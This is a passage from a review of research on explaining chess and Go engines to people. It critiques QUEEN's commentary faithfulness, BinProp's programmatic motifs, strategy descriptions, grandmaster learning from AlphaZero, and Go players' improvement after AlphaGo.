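The grades also call for some caution, because GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the examples that QUEEN first learned from and gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts. This is not necessarily favouritism, because when Hebbar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade its own comments, it did not rank them first, and a second judge produced the same ranking. But the paper reports no human judges, so there is only indirect evidence that people would find QUEEN's explanations clear, let alone learn from them.

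### Whether the stated reason decided the move

QUEEN both chooses the move and writes the explanation, but its stated reasons can still differ from what decided the choice. Bhaskar and colleagues recognise this risk, and they tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's preferred move and makes up a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time.

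This is decent evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that QUEEN used its written reasoning to choose the move. QUEEN could select a move by a calculation that never appears in the text and then justify it. The result also limits what QUEEN can teach about Leela. In more than half of these positions, a player who wants to know why Leela prefers a move gets a weaker player's argument for a different move.

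The training data gives a reason for doubt. When the second language model merged three explanations, its instructions fixed the best move in advance by comparing the numerical evaluations. It had to keep that move even if the prose about another one sounded more favourable. The researchers then replaced the evaluation in the merged text with Stockfish's. QUEEN therefore learned from explanations written to support a move that had already been chosen by numerical evaluation.

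An alternative version of QUEEN separates the explanations from the evaluation even more clearly. It started from explanations built with templates instead of GPT-5.6-Sol's examples. Stockfish's neural network evaluated the positions in the search, while the templates described changes in the old handcrafted evaluation terms, such as pawn structure and mobility. An explanation could correctly state that a move connects two pawns, even though the network that scored the move has no term for connected pawns. This version was stronger than the original after each of the first four stages with reported ratings (2497 against 2346 at the last of them). Strong play evidently doesn't require training explanations that describe what the evaluator computed.

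A language model writes from left to right, so a sentence can influence only what comes after it. In the sample explanation, QUEEN describes the position in general terms, names the queen's move to c2 as best, and only then gives its purpose and the drawbacks of the alternatives. Those later sentences cannot have caused the choice. They may still describe it correctly if they draw on the same internal calculation that produced the choice, but this would need testing.

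Researchers could test the reasoning written before a move by editing it and letting the model continue. If LoGos wrote that a group was in danger, they could change the text to say that the group was safe and see whether LoGos still played the rescuing move. To test commentary written after a move, they could intervene on Leela's activations, as Jenner and colleagues did when they studied look-ahead. If QUEEN praised a move for protecting the king, they could suppress the part of the activations that seems to encode king safety. For comparison, they could make equally large changes in random directions. If the explanation is faithful, suppressing king safety should remove both the stated reason and the preference for the move. If QUEEN kept the move but gave a new reason for it, the first reason probably did not decide the move.

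## Explanations tested on positions they were not made from

Researchers can also test an explanation without looking inside the network. If "Black's king is exposed" explains why White stands better, the same feature should help tell good positions from bad in continuations that nobody used to write the explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out this idea for language models. An ideal explanation should apply to unseen inputs, and people's predictions from it should match what the model does.

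Two studies from 2026 apply the idea to chess. Press and Golubev test whether a motif still separates better positions from worse ones in new continuations. Cui and colleagues test whether a player can follow a written strategy when the opponent leaves the main line.

### Motifs written as short programs

Press and Golubev explain a move by comparing it with a weaker one and naming the motifs that become true after the better move but not after the weaker one. Each motif must be a Python function that takes a board and returns True or False, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a king counts as "exposed".

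Their method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), first builds a library of motifs. It uses 200,000 positions from online games. Stockfish rates half of them as better for the player to move by 125 to 250 centipawns (the winning set) and half as worse by the same margin (the losing set). The library grows in a loop:

1. A language model proposes a motif as a program, which must still make sense if White and Black swap places.
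2. BinProp runs the program on both sets and subtracts the share of losing positions where the motif holds from the share of winning ones. "The player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. A motif needs a gap of more than one point.
3. BinProp checks for repetition. If more than 70% of the winning positions with the new motif also have one already in the library, it rejects the new motif, unless the new one has the larger gap and can replace the old one.
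4. The language model sees the result and tries again, for 100 proposals in all.

To explain a move, BinProp uses eight sample boards, four from continuations of the better move and four from continuations of the weaker one. A motif's fit is either the percentage of the first four boards on which it holds or the percentage of the other four from which it is absent, whichever is lower. BinProp multiplies the fit by the gap and picks the three motifs with the highest products.

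### Why "Black has a pawn on d6" fails

The eight sample boards are too few to show that a motif matters. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the engine's best move captures on d4 with a pawn, and the weaker move captures on b5 with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" holds on every board that follows the pawn capture and on none that follow the queen capture, but this difference does little to explain why one side is better.

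To catch such motifs, the researchers test them on 24 new boards for each of 100 positions from master games. In each position, the best move gives an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns, and the alternative is at least 75 centipawns worse. Stockfish plays out several continuations, and the researchers keep only quiet boards of three kinds:

- Eight positives, which follow the best move and keep its advantage.
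- Eight negatives, which follow the weaker move and lack the advantage.
- Eight nearby negatives, which also follow the best move, but where the player with the advantage later makes a weaker move and loses it.

A nearby negative has the same moves as a good continuation, except for the last move by each side. Here the pawn is still on d6 but the advantage is gone, so the pawn alone cannot explain the advantage.

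The researchers calculate the share of correct answers in each group and take the lowest of the three as the motif's score. The table compares three poor rules with an invented useful one. For simplicity, the d6 rule is assumed to separate the first two groups perfectly and fail on every nearby negative.

| Rule | Positives | Negatives | Nearby negatives | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
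| Always True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always False | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Black has a pawn on d6" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Useful motif | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A motif's score is its lowest value across the three groups, so it has to succeed on all three to score well. The d6 rule and "always False" therefore both score zero, whereas an average would give them 0.67.

Nearby negatives also improve on a test with random positions, which can easily miss a rare exception, because they come from a deliberate search for boards that look right but have the wrong result. The search varies only one move by each side, though, so it can still miss a condition that rarely changes in the final moves.

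### What the scores mean

Press and Golubev ran BinProp with eight language models and compared it with direct prompting, in which the model sees the same eight sample boards and writes up to three motifs of its own. BinProp raised the average score for every model, though for one of them the 95% interval for the gain included zero. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved the most. The researchers also used it to test two kinds of explanation from earlier work:

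| Explanations by Fable 5 | Average score in chess |
|---|---|
| Plans in the style of Cui and colleagues | 0.024 |
| Direct prompting | 0.031 |
| Concept-guided commentary | 0.051 |
| BinProp | 0.296 |

Directly prompted motifs tended to describe the sample boards. One by Fable 5 required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5, but every nearby negative also met this condition. There were exceptions. A motif by another model, which required an advanced white bishop attacking a square next to Black's king, scored 0.875.

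The comparison with commentary (the kind that names concepts read from a chess engine's activations) is less even than it looks in the table. Fable 5 had to translate the commentary into programs before scoring, and a comment with no working program that passed the checks got zero, whereas BinProp's motifs are already programs and needed no translation. The plans were at a further disadvantage because advice such as "answer the bishop capture with a queen capture" applies only at one moment, while the test boards lie 8 to 26 half-moves after the starting position.

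In Go, with KataGo as the judge, BinProp again helped all eight models, and Fable 5's score rose from 0.159 to 0.314. One motif estimated territory from the density of nearby stones. Another compared how many stones each side had in groups with only one or two liberties.

These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Tossing a fair coin for every board would average about 0.5 in each group, and the lowest of the three results would average 0.35. No model's ordinary average in chess or Go reaches that. But the coin is an unfair baseline, because a real chess feature tends to persist from one board to the next. If White has a passed pawn on all 24 boards, the motif scores zero however important the pawn is, whereas coin tosses vary within every group and so avoid a zero. A better baseline would use arbitrary features that persist as long as real ones do.

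BinProp is partly protected against arbitrary rules, because a rule that applied at random would show no gap between winning and losing positions and would never enter the library. Choosing motifs that fit the sample boards also matters. When the researchers ignored fit and chose the motifs with the largest gaps, the score for one model, Qwen3.5, fell from 0.178 to 0.016. Among motifs that fit, a random choice worked about as well as BinProp's ranking.

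There is also evidence that the score reflects something about chess. Press and Golubev drew sets of ten motifs, fitted one weight per motif to predict Stockfish's evaluations, and used the weighted sum to choose between pairs of continuations. Sets with higher scores led to choices that matched Stockfish's more often, with a correlation of 0.66. Some correlation is expected, since both measures reward motifs that separate the results of better and worse moves. Still, the better sets did help with the choice, which a simple sum of motifs might not have done. The score is therefore a reasonable check on whether a motif is true of the game, judged by Stockfish's evaluations.

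However, the check tests the program, not the prose that the player reads. Many of the best motifs can be satisfied in several ways. One by Fable 5 holds if there is a profitable capture, a weak enemy pawn under siege, a safe advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, among other things. When BinProp explains a move, it finds which alternative applies and reports the facts on the board. For a position from a game between Magnus Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, these included a white bishop on d3 attacking g6 and h7. The player sees one alternative with its squares, but the score is for the whole motif, so that alternative could be much less reliable than the score suggests.

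### What the masters preferred

Fifteen titled players compared the explanations. Three were International Masters, and most of the others held the lower title of FIDE Master. Each question showed two positions and two explanations written with the same language model, one from BinProp and one from direct prompting. The players chose the explanation that better showed why a position favoured White or Black, without knowing the methods or the scores.

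Participants chose BinProp in 59.9% of 232 responses, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no preference. They chose the explanation with the higher score 60.8% of the time, and the interval for that figure also just includes 50%.

Press and Golubev also report that the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6% on questions where every player agreed, but this adds little to the main result. Suppose every player has a 60% chance of choosing BinProp on every question. Two players will both choose it 36% of the time and both reject it 16% of the time, so they choose it on 69% of the questions where they agree. With three players, the figure is 77%. Keeping only unanimous questions therefore magnifies a small preference, even if those questions are no clearer than the rest. The interval for the unanimous questions, 48.4% to 94.7%, also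 includes 50%.

This study measured whether strong players found the explanations plausible. It did not test whether they could find a motif in a new game or use it to choose a move. The modest preference is still useful to know, because players are unlikely to study an explanation they find unconvincing.

### Turning an engine's strategy into words

Cui and colleagues want a text that helps someone play. They define a strategy as a rule that gives a move for every position in which it is the player's turn. No text could cover all of those, so they start from a short puzzle and keep a small part of the strategy:

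1. At each of the solver's turns, Stockfish supplies its best move.
2. At each of the opponent's turns, they keep only Stockfish's three highest-ranked replies.
3. They repeat this until the puzzle ends, which gives a small tree of moves.
4. A language model turns the tree into a short description.

For a puzzle of three half-moves, the tree contains seven moves: the solver's first move, three replies and an answer to each. The description might give a king capture as the first move, followed by the answers to a queen exchange, a bishop capture and a check.

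A reader then plays the puzzle with the description in view. Testing only the main line could miss serious gaps, so the researchers also try other replies. After the reader's first move, they take Stockfish's three best replies, record the reader's answer to each, and continue from the resulting position that is worst for the reader. For example, if the three answers leave the reader with win probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, the test continues from the position at 0.30, whereas a test with only the first reply would continue from 0.85. When the puzzle ends, Stockfish evaluates the final position, and the Lichess curve converts this evaluation to a win probability, which is the reader's score.

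The writer has usually seen these other replies, because the tree it describes and the test both use the opponent's three best moves. As long as the reader follows the strategy, the test stays inside that tree. It measures whether the text kept the side branches, which is less demanding than a test on fresh positions. A stricter version would give the writer only the main line and test the reader on the other replies.

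### How well readers could play from the words

The main experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles. The readers were two OpenAI language models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. In the results below, o3 wrote all the prose.

| What the reader received | o3 as reader | gpt-oss-120b as reader |
|---|---|---|
| The board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept words | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Prose written from concept words | 0.648 | 0.475 |
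| Prose written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same prose after revision | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The raw tree | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| For comparison, Stockfish's own moves | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Concept words such as "fork" or "king safety" did not help o3 and helped gpt-oss-120b, the weaker reader, only somewhat. The words were accurate, since they came from themes that Lichess players had voted on, but they don't specify which piece to move. Prose based on them helped gpt-oss-120b more, and Cui and colleagues attribute part of that gain to o3 adding moves it had worked out itself. Such additions can be wrong, as in one puzzle where Black's only legal capture was to take a rook with the king, but each language model recommended a queen capture in the prose it wrote from the concept words.

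The researchers call prose "beneficial but lossy" because it usually conveyed less than the raw tree, but the results differed by reader. With o3 as the reader, none of the eight kinds of prose based on the tree beat it, though one matched it. With gpt-oss-120b, four did better than the tree. A weaker reader may get more from a clear summary than from complete data, which would make sense for people too.

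Prose is also shorter, which helps human readers. When the researchers kept six replies at every turn, some of the raw trees became too long for o3 to read. The prose descriptions grew much more slowly and led to roughly similar play.

Cui and colleagues then recruited 30 university students, most with Chess.com ratings of up to 2000. The 30 puzzles came from a children's chess tactics book. Every student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3, and the researchers rotated the puzzles among these conditions. The text stayed on screen throughout. The best possible score was 0.722.

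| Reader | Opponent's replies tested | No text | Book's solution | o3's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Main line only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Students | Three replies | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | Main line only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |
| o3 | Three replies | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

The book and o3's descriptions both helped the students. The descriptions did slightly better than the book on the main line and slightly worse with three replies. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the students' scores, which was about 0.12. With three replies, the strongest group (rated 1301 to 2000) gained 0.069 from the book but only 0.028 from o3's descriptions. This group had less room to improve, and nobody in the study was close to professional strength.

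The language model was a poor stand-in for the students. It played perfectly on the main line with o3's descriptions, while the students closed a little over half the gap to the best possible score. With three replies, o3 did better with its own description, but the students did better with the book. Testing descriptions only on language models could therefore lead researchers to pick the wrong one for people.

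### Following a move and knowing the reason

The descriptions name the moves, which suits Cui and colleagues' purpose but also means a reader can score well by copying. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, measured how much a text conveys once the moves are removed. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose moves in endgame puzzles and explained them. Two other language models then tried to identify each move from the board and the explanation.

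On a subset of 50 puzzles, the two readers named the right move first 68% and 74% of the time when the text mentioned that move. After Parfenova masked the moves, the rate fell to between 2% and 7%, hardly better than with the board alone. Both readers were weak at chess and failed to return a usable move for more than half of the masked texts, so a grandmaster might find the right move far more often. The result still shows that a reader can succeed almost entirely because the text names the move.

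In GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of rook endings, using a motif word typical of such endings made the text fit the chosen move better but did not improve the move itself. A reader recovered the chosen move 52% of the time when the explanation used such a word, and 40% of the time when it did not. But the chosen move was correct only 9% of the time with a motif word, compared with 14% without one.

A description can also lead to the right move while misstating the position. In the puzzle with the king capture, o3 told Black to capture "the d6-knight", though the piece on d6 was a rook. A reader who follows the instruction still makes the right move, so the error doesn't affect the score. In one of the students' puzzles, o3 wrote that White's queen captures a pawn on d5, but the piece was a knight. Hebbar and colleagues' claim-by-claim checks would be better suited to finding both mistakes.

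The book's solution to that second puzzle is shorter and more instructive. White gives up the queen temporarily and regains it with a knight fork, ending up a piece ahead. A student could look for the same idea in another game. o3's description also includes the fork, but places it among instructions for other replies and presents the queen capture as "the key move to remember", although that capture is useful only in this position. Under Cui and colleagues' scoring, the two texts would receive the same score if they led to the same moves.

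### Two meanings of "faithful"

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the strategy well enough for a player to choose the intended moves. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for an accurate account of the model's reasoning. The two meanings match only if programs with the same outputs use the same reasoning.

Researchers who study language models also disagree about this. They use "simulatability" to mean how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which people or language models make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a shift from internal faithfulness towards usefulness. According to that paper's title, language models acting as readers can bypass the explanation. In chess, a strong reader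 could ignore the text and solve the puzzle. Cui and colleagues partly account for this by comparing each reader's scores with and without a description.

The second view fits the chess evidence better. A text that sends the king to capture a rook but calls the rook a knight recovers the strategy perfectly while misdescribing the position. Cui and colleagues' test therefore measures only how usable a text is while the player has it. Press and Golubev do not claim to reproduce the engine's internal reasoning, and their score measures whether a motif is true of positions close to the one it explains.

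For many students, an explanation only needs to be true and usable. A coach could reasonably choose examples from BinProp's library for a lesson on king safety and use the nearby negatives to show where the lesson does not apply. These pairs of positions may be more useful to a student than the written explanations, because they show an advantage disappearing after one bad move.

The lack of faithfulness matters more for a professional who wants to learn from the engine. Press and Golubev's test can confirm a proposed motif, but it can't show whether the engine relies on something better that nobody has proposed. The test can also confirm the engine's mistakes. If it uses KataGo, for example, the false motif "the large ring is safe" could pass.

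### Whether a language model can propose something new

The eight language models produced 192 chess motifs in total, most of them familiar. Almost every library includes material advantage, and most include the bishop pair. Rooks on open files, passed pawns, knight outposts and exposed kings also recur. This is to be expected, since the models learned chess largely from human writing.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues, as Schut and colleagues do, that new concepts may need new words. Chess players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" through shared games and long discussion, but no shared vocabulary exists yet for AlphaZero's play. On this view, a language model that explains moves in existing terms will leave out whatever those terms don't cover.

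BinProp partly avoids this limit because its motifs are programs, which can measure quantities that have no name. One motif by Anthropic's Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that would expose the moving piece to a profitable capture. It holds when the opponent's share is at least 12 percentage points higher and certain other conditions are met. Players know the feeling of having no safe moves, but they don't normally measure it this way. Another motif, by GLM-5.2, compares material only within the sixteen squares from c3 to f6. Either motif could be a useful refinement of an old idea or a statistical regularity that no player could apply during a game.

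The more successful motifs also tend to be more complicated. In the two runs with the highest scores, 76% of the motifs combined at least two chess concepts, compared with 32% in the two runs with the lowest scores. These combinations may contain something new, but a rule with half a dozen conditions is hard to remember, and players would need to learn which conditions matter.

BinProp's filter can exclude rare discoveries because a motif must appear at least one percentage point more often in winning positions than in losing ones. A pattern that appears in one winning position in 200 and never in a losing one has a gap of only half a point, so BinProp rejects it. The ranking also favours common ideas because it multiplies gap by fit. A material advantage with a gap of 56 points and a fit of 50% scores 28, while a rare motif with a gap of 5 points and a perfect fit scores 5. Random selection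 among fitting motifs did about as well, so the researchers could drop this preference with little loss. A lower threshold would admit rarer patterns, but more positions would be needed to distinguish them from chance. The library also comes from games between people, so patterns that arise mainly in engine play may hardly occur in it.

Press and Golubev also applied the method to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared the move with three alternatives from KataGo, played out eight half-moves after each, and found three motifs that were present after AlphaGo's move but not after the others. If a coin toss decided whether a motif was present on each of the four resulting boards, one motif in 16 would show this pattern, or about two in a library of 35 (the size of Opus 5's library for Go). The three motifs may describe real benefits of the move, but the comparison is weak evidence that they explain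 it.

They also used an enlarged library to explain nine mistakes by world champions and other leading players, including Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. If a familiar motif explains why a move that a grandmaster missed was better than the one played, the player may have known the idea and failed to see that it applied. The explanation would still be worth showing to the player. To call a motif new, researchers would need stronger evidence, such as a finding that grandmasters could not state the rule beforehand and misjudged positions containing the motif more often than similar positions without it.

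## Whether human players have learned new patterns

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three grades of machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also communicates this to people in a way that measurably improves their performance.

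*Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo in the lowest grade because it plays superbly but gives no explanations. An explanation reaches the highest grade only if it makes players better at new positions than players who studied the same examples without it. The 2026 human tests of motifs and written strategies did not measure this, since the players either judged the explanations or had the text in front of them while they played.

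The first experiment to meet Michie's standard, by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in 2018, did not involve a board game. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program had learned from examples.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked whether a correct explanation could also make people play worse. They disguised noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as the Island Game so that participants could not rely on habit. The nine squares become nine territories on three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines of noughts and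 crosses exactly.

A program called MIPlain learned how to win and expressed its strategy as rules. The rules use the idea of a pair, which means two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and the position after the block must be one that you can win in two.

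Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They then trained on nine more and were tested on rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone was shown the right moves, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the explanations.

Ai and colleagues compared 58 online participants with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group. Explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins but improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.8% of the time if explanations had no effect). The group with explanations got worse on three-move wins (p = 0.005). Because testing three kinds of position makes a chance finding more likely, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to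 about 0.017. Only the decline on three-move wins is significant at that threshold.

The researchers explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation has to be simple enough to learn, and applying it has to take less effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails the second condition because it saves no work. The three-move rule fails the first. If a learner has m templates for clauses, p basic terms and at most j conditions per clause, then the number of possible theories with n clauses is about

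m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

Four templates, two terms and two conditions give about a million possible theories of four clauses. The full three-move rule has seven clauses, which raises the number to about 34 billion. Someone who grasps only part of such a rule may play worse than someone who ignores it.

This account fits the results, but the researchers estimated how many clauses people could handle from written answers in the same experiment, so other groups would have to confirm it. A sample of nine university students was too small to be conclusive, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think many of the adults in those trials already knew the game too well to improve, while the school pupils had too much information to take in.

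Chess endings pose a similar problem on a larger scale. When only a few pieces remain, a computer can calculate exactly how many moves a forced win takes, but it is difficult to turn those answers into something a person can use. Early researchers trained decision trees, which classify a position through a series of questions about its features, to reproduce the computer's results. As Ai and colleagues recount, chess experts found the trees hard to understand because they were so complex. A later project limited each definition to about seven clauses, an estimate of what short-term memory can hold, but its strategies covered only wins at depth 0 or 1.

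### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's puzzles

Schut and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether experts can learn new patterns from a network. Four grandmasters took part, named in the preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One had an Elo rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three were between 2700 and 2800. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts that had passed the filters for teachability and novelty.

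In the study, the grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some side variations. Finally, they tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts throughout. Nobody told them in words what each concept was or which puzzles illustrated it.

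| Grandmaster | Concepts | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 but not 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

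Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The results were eight increases, three ties and two decreases, for a net gain of 11 correct answers, and this implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin than the article suggests.

The researchers give the concept that includes the bishop move to g5 as an example of success. In the first phase, the grandmaster chose the natural developing move to e3 and did not find AlphaZero's move in any of the concept's four puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained why it helps to provoke Black's pawn to h6. If White moves the bishop straight to e3, Black can trade knights, move the other knight to h5 and then push a pawn to f5. With the pawn on h6, that plan is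 weaker, and White can target the pawn in a kingside advance.

In the last phase, the same player solved two of the four new puzzles. In one, White's bishop goes to b3 so that a black rook has to defend a pawn passively. In the other, Black's bishop goes to c6, which discourages White from advancing a pawn to f4 and makes Black's pieces more active. Like the move to g5, both are quiet moves that restrict the opponent before any direct action.

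It is less clear that the player learned the part the researchers consider new, which is the long-term queen sacrifice that becomes possible once the pawn is on h6. The grandmaster's published comment on the puzzle doesn't mention the sacrifice, and neither of the new puzzles seems to involve one. A player could have solved both by learning to look harder for quiet restricting moves, which is useful but not a new pattern.

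The researchers also picked this example from 13 concepts because the player improved. A grandmaster who had a 25% chance of solving any puzzle and learned nothing would have about an 8% chance of solving none of the first four and at least two of the next four. Among 13 concepts, about one would show such a jump by luck.

The example of unsuccessful learning concerns playing for space and active pieces despite having less material. In the first phase, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 but missed a later queen move in its line. In the last phase, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move to a4 but rejected it because Black could move a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as misplaced on c5, and its line continued by advancing the pawn and weakening Black's pawns.

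Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept. But the player had applied the concept correctly before any teaching and later rejected a move because of one specific reply. This fits the suggestion in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* that grandmasters may miss such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. The player may have known the concept throughout and misjudged the position after the rook move.

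### What else could have raised the scores

The puzzles before and after teaching were different, so the later ones may have been easier. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so any difference in difficulty would be accidental. If all 103 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 25% against 47% about 2% of the time. The answers are not fully independent, because they come from four people and puzzles for one concept resemble each other, so the true figure is probably higher. Luck could explain the whole gain, but it is not the most likely explanation.

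A larger problem is that no grandmaster studied a different set of positions for comparison, although the student networks had a control of this kind. The grandmasters may have improved because they learned the particular concepts, or because they had seen 12 to 16 examples of AlphaZero's play and knew what sort of answer to expect. A strong player who has seen several puzzles in which the natural move is wrong will spend longer looking at unnatural moves.

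Schut and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 article that the puzzles may have primed players to search for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that top players already look for such moves and so should be less susceptible to this priming than weaker players. That is plausible, but some of the benefit was general even for the student networks. The grandmasters also received no concept labels, so they had to work out which puzzles belonged together, which makes concept-specific learning harder.

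Another difficulty is that only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. The preprint reports that grandmasters often mentioned this move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. They got no credit in those cases, even though they had noticed the idea. But the player who chose g4 got full credit without seeing all of AlphaZero's plan.

A move that differs from AlphaZero's may also be good. Schut and colleagues point out that people often simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a mistake, while AlphaZero has no reason to finish quickly. A grandmaster who picks the safer win might lose almost nothing in win probability. Scoring each answer by how much it lowers the win probability, as estimated by a long search, would separate such choices from errors and show whether the players' new choices were stronger or only more like AlphaZero's.

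The players weren't tested again later, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. It also doesn't show whether they used the ideas in tournament games. The researchers fixed the amount of study time to fit the players' schedules, and they think more time might have led to deeper insights.

The 2025 article reports the same four players and the same scores as the preprint. It adds the number of puzzles solved and the results by concept, discusses priming, and calls for a larger study. It does not add a control group, accept alternative moves as correct, or report a retest. Its abstract fairly calls the study "preliminary" and a proof of concept. The researchers did not publish individual answers, to protect the players' privacy, so outsiders can't rescore them with another engine.

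The study shows that four of the world's best players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing some of its lines. By Michie's standard, an ultra-strong learner has to communicate what it has learned, but here the grandmasters had to infer the concept from moves. Nobody checked whether what they inferred matched the concept vector used to select the puzzles.

### Learning from engines without explanations

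Go players began learning from programs long before anyone offered them extracted concepts. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a diagonal approach to an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned from childhood to make such moves only on the third or fourth line. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind says that people now consider the idea of playing one on the fifth line reasonable. He also says that AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences, then replaced some of them with its own. According to Silver, Go players studied the new sequences, which became the norm in top-level competition.

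Silver helped to build the program, so his account needs independent support. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide some in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo estimated the win rate after the player's move and after its own. The quality of the player's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a win rate of 52% and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97.

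The quality of human play stayed fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to play new sequences earlier in their games. The first move that creates a sequence absent from all earlier games in the collection studied normally comes later as the collection grows, but it came earlier after superhuman programs arrived.

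A regression compares the quality of these novel moves with all the others. It controls for the player and the move number, and gives the following scores in percentage points of win rate:

| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| First novel move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the programs arrived, moves that departed from known sequences were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse, because they improved by 1.1 points while other moves improved by 0.6.

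Each game has only one first novel move, which contributes about 3% of the total gain in a 60-move record, so this result doesn't show that novel moves account for most of the improvement. A new move could also improve later ones by leading to positions that players have learned to handle better, but the regression doesn't measure that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

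They did test whether players had simply memorised KataGo's choices:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had left all earlier sequences, but quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at the first move after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. These replies also improved.
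- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if these had come before AlphaGo. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so most of the novel sequences were not copies of those games.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that players only recited whole games. They are weaker evidence against copying in general, because Go players often memorise sequences for one corner. A player can copy a program's corner sequence and still reach a whole-board position at move 30 that nobody has seen before, because the other corners are different.

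Moves that differ from KataGo's first choice can also come from copying, since a player may have learned KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice. Players can also learn which moves to avoid. If an engine repeatedly shows that a traditional move loses 5 points, a player can drop it without knowing the reason, and the replacement will probably be better even if it isn't KataGo's first choice. Researchers could test for copying by excluding moves that continue local sequences known to come from programs, then checking whether the remaining moves still improved.

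KataGo grades players who may have trained with it, and a player who adopts one of its mistaken judgements will score higher. The errors that attackers have exposed are rare in normal play, so they are unlikely to explain a broad improvement. Still, grading the players with a second kind of program would be a useful check.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), tried to find out which kind of information helped. It examined 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. On average, a player's move had a win rate 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's, and the median gap was 1.7 points. The study compared three periods. Before March 2016, superhuman programs did not exist. From March 2016, players could see AlphaGo's moves. From October 2017, they could also use open-source programs such as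 Leela Zero, which show how the program would answer each alternative and how the win probability would change.

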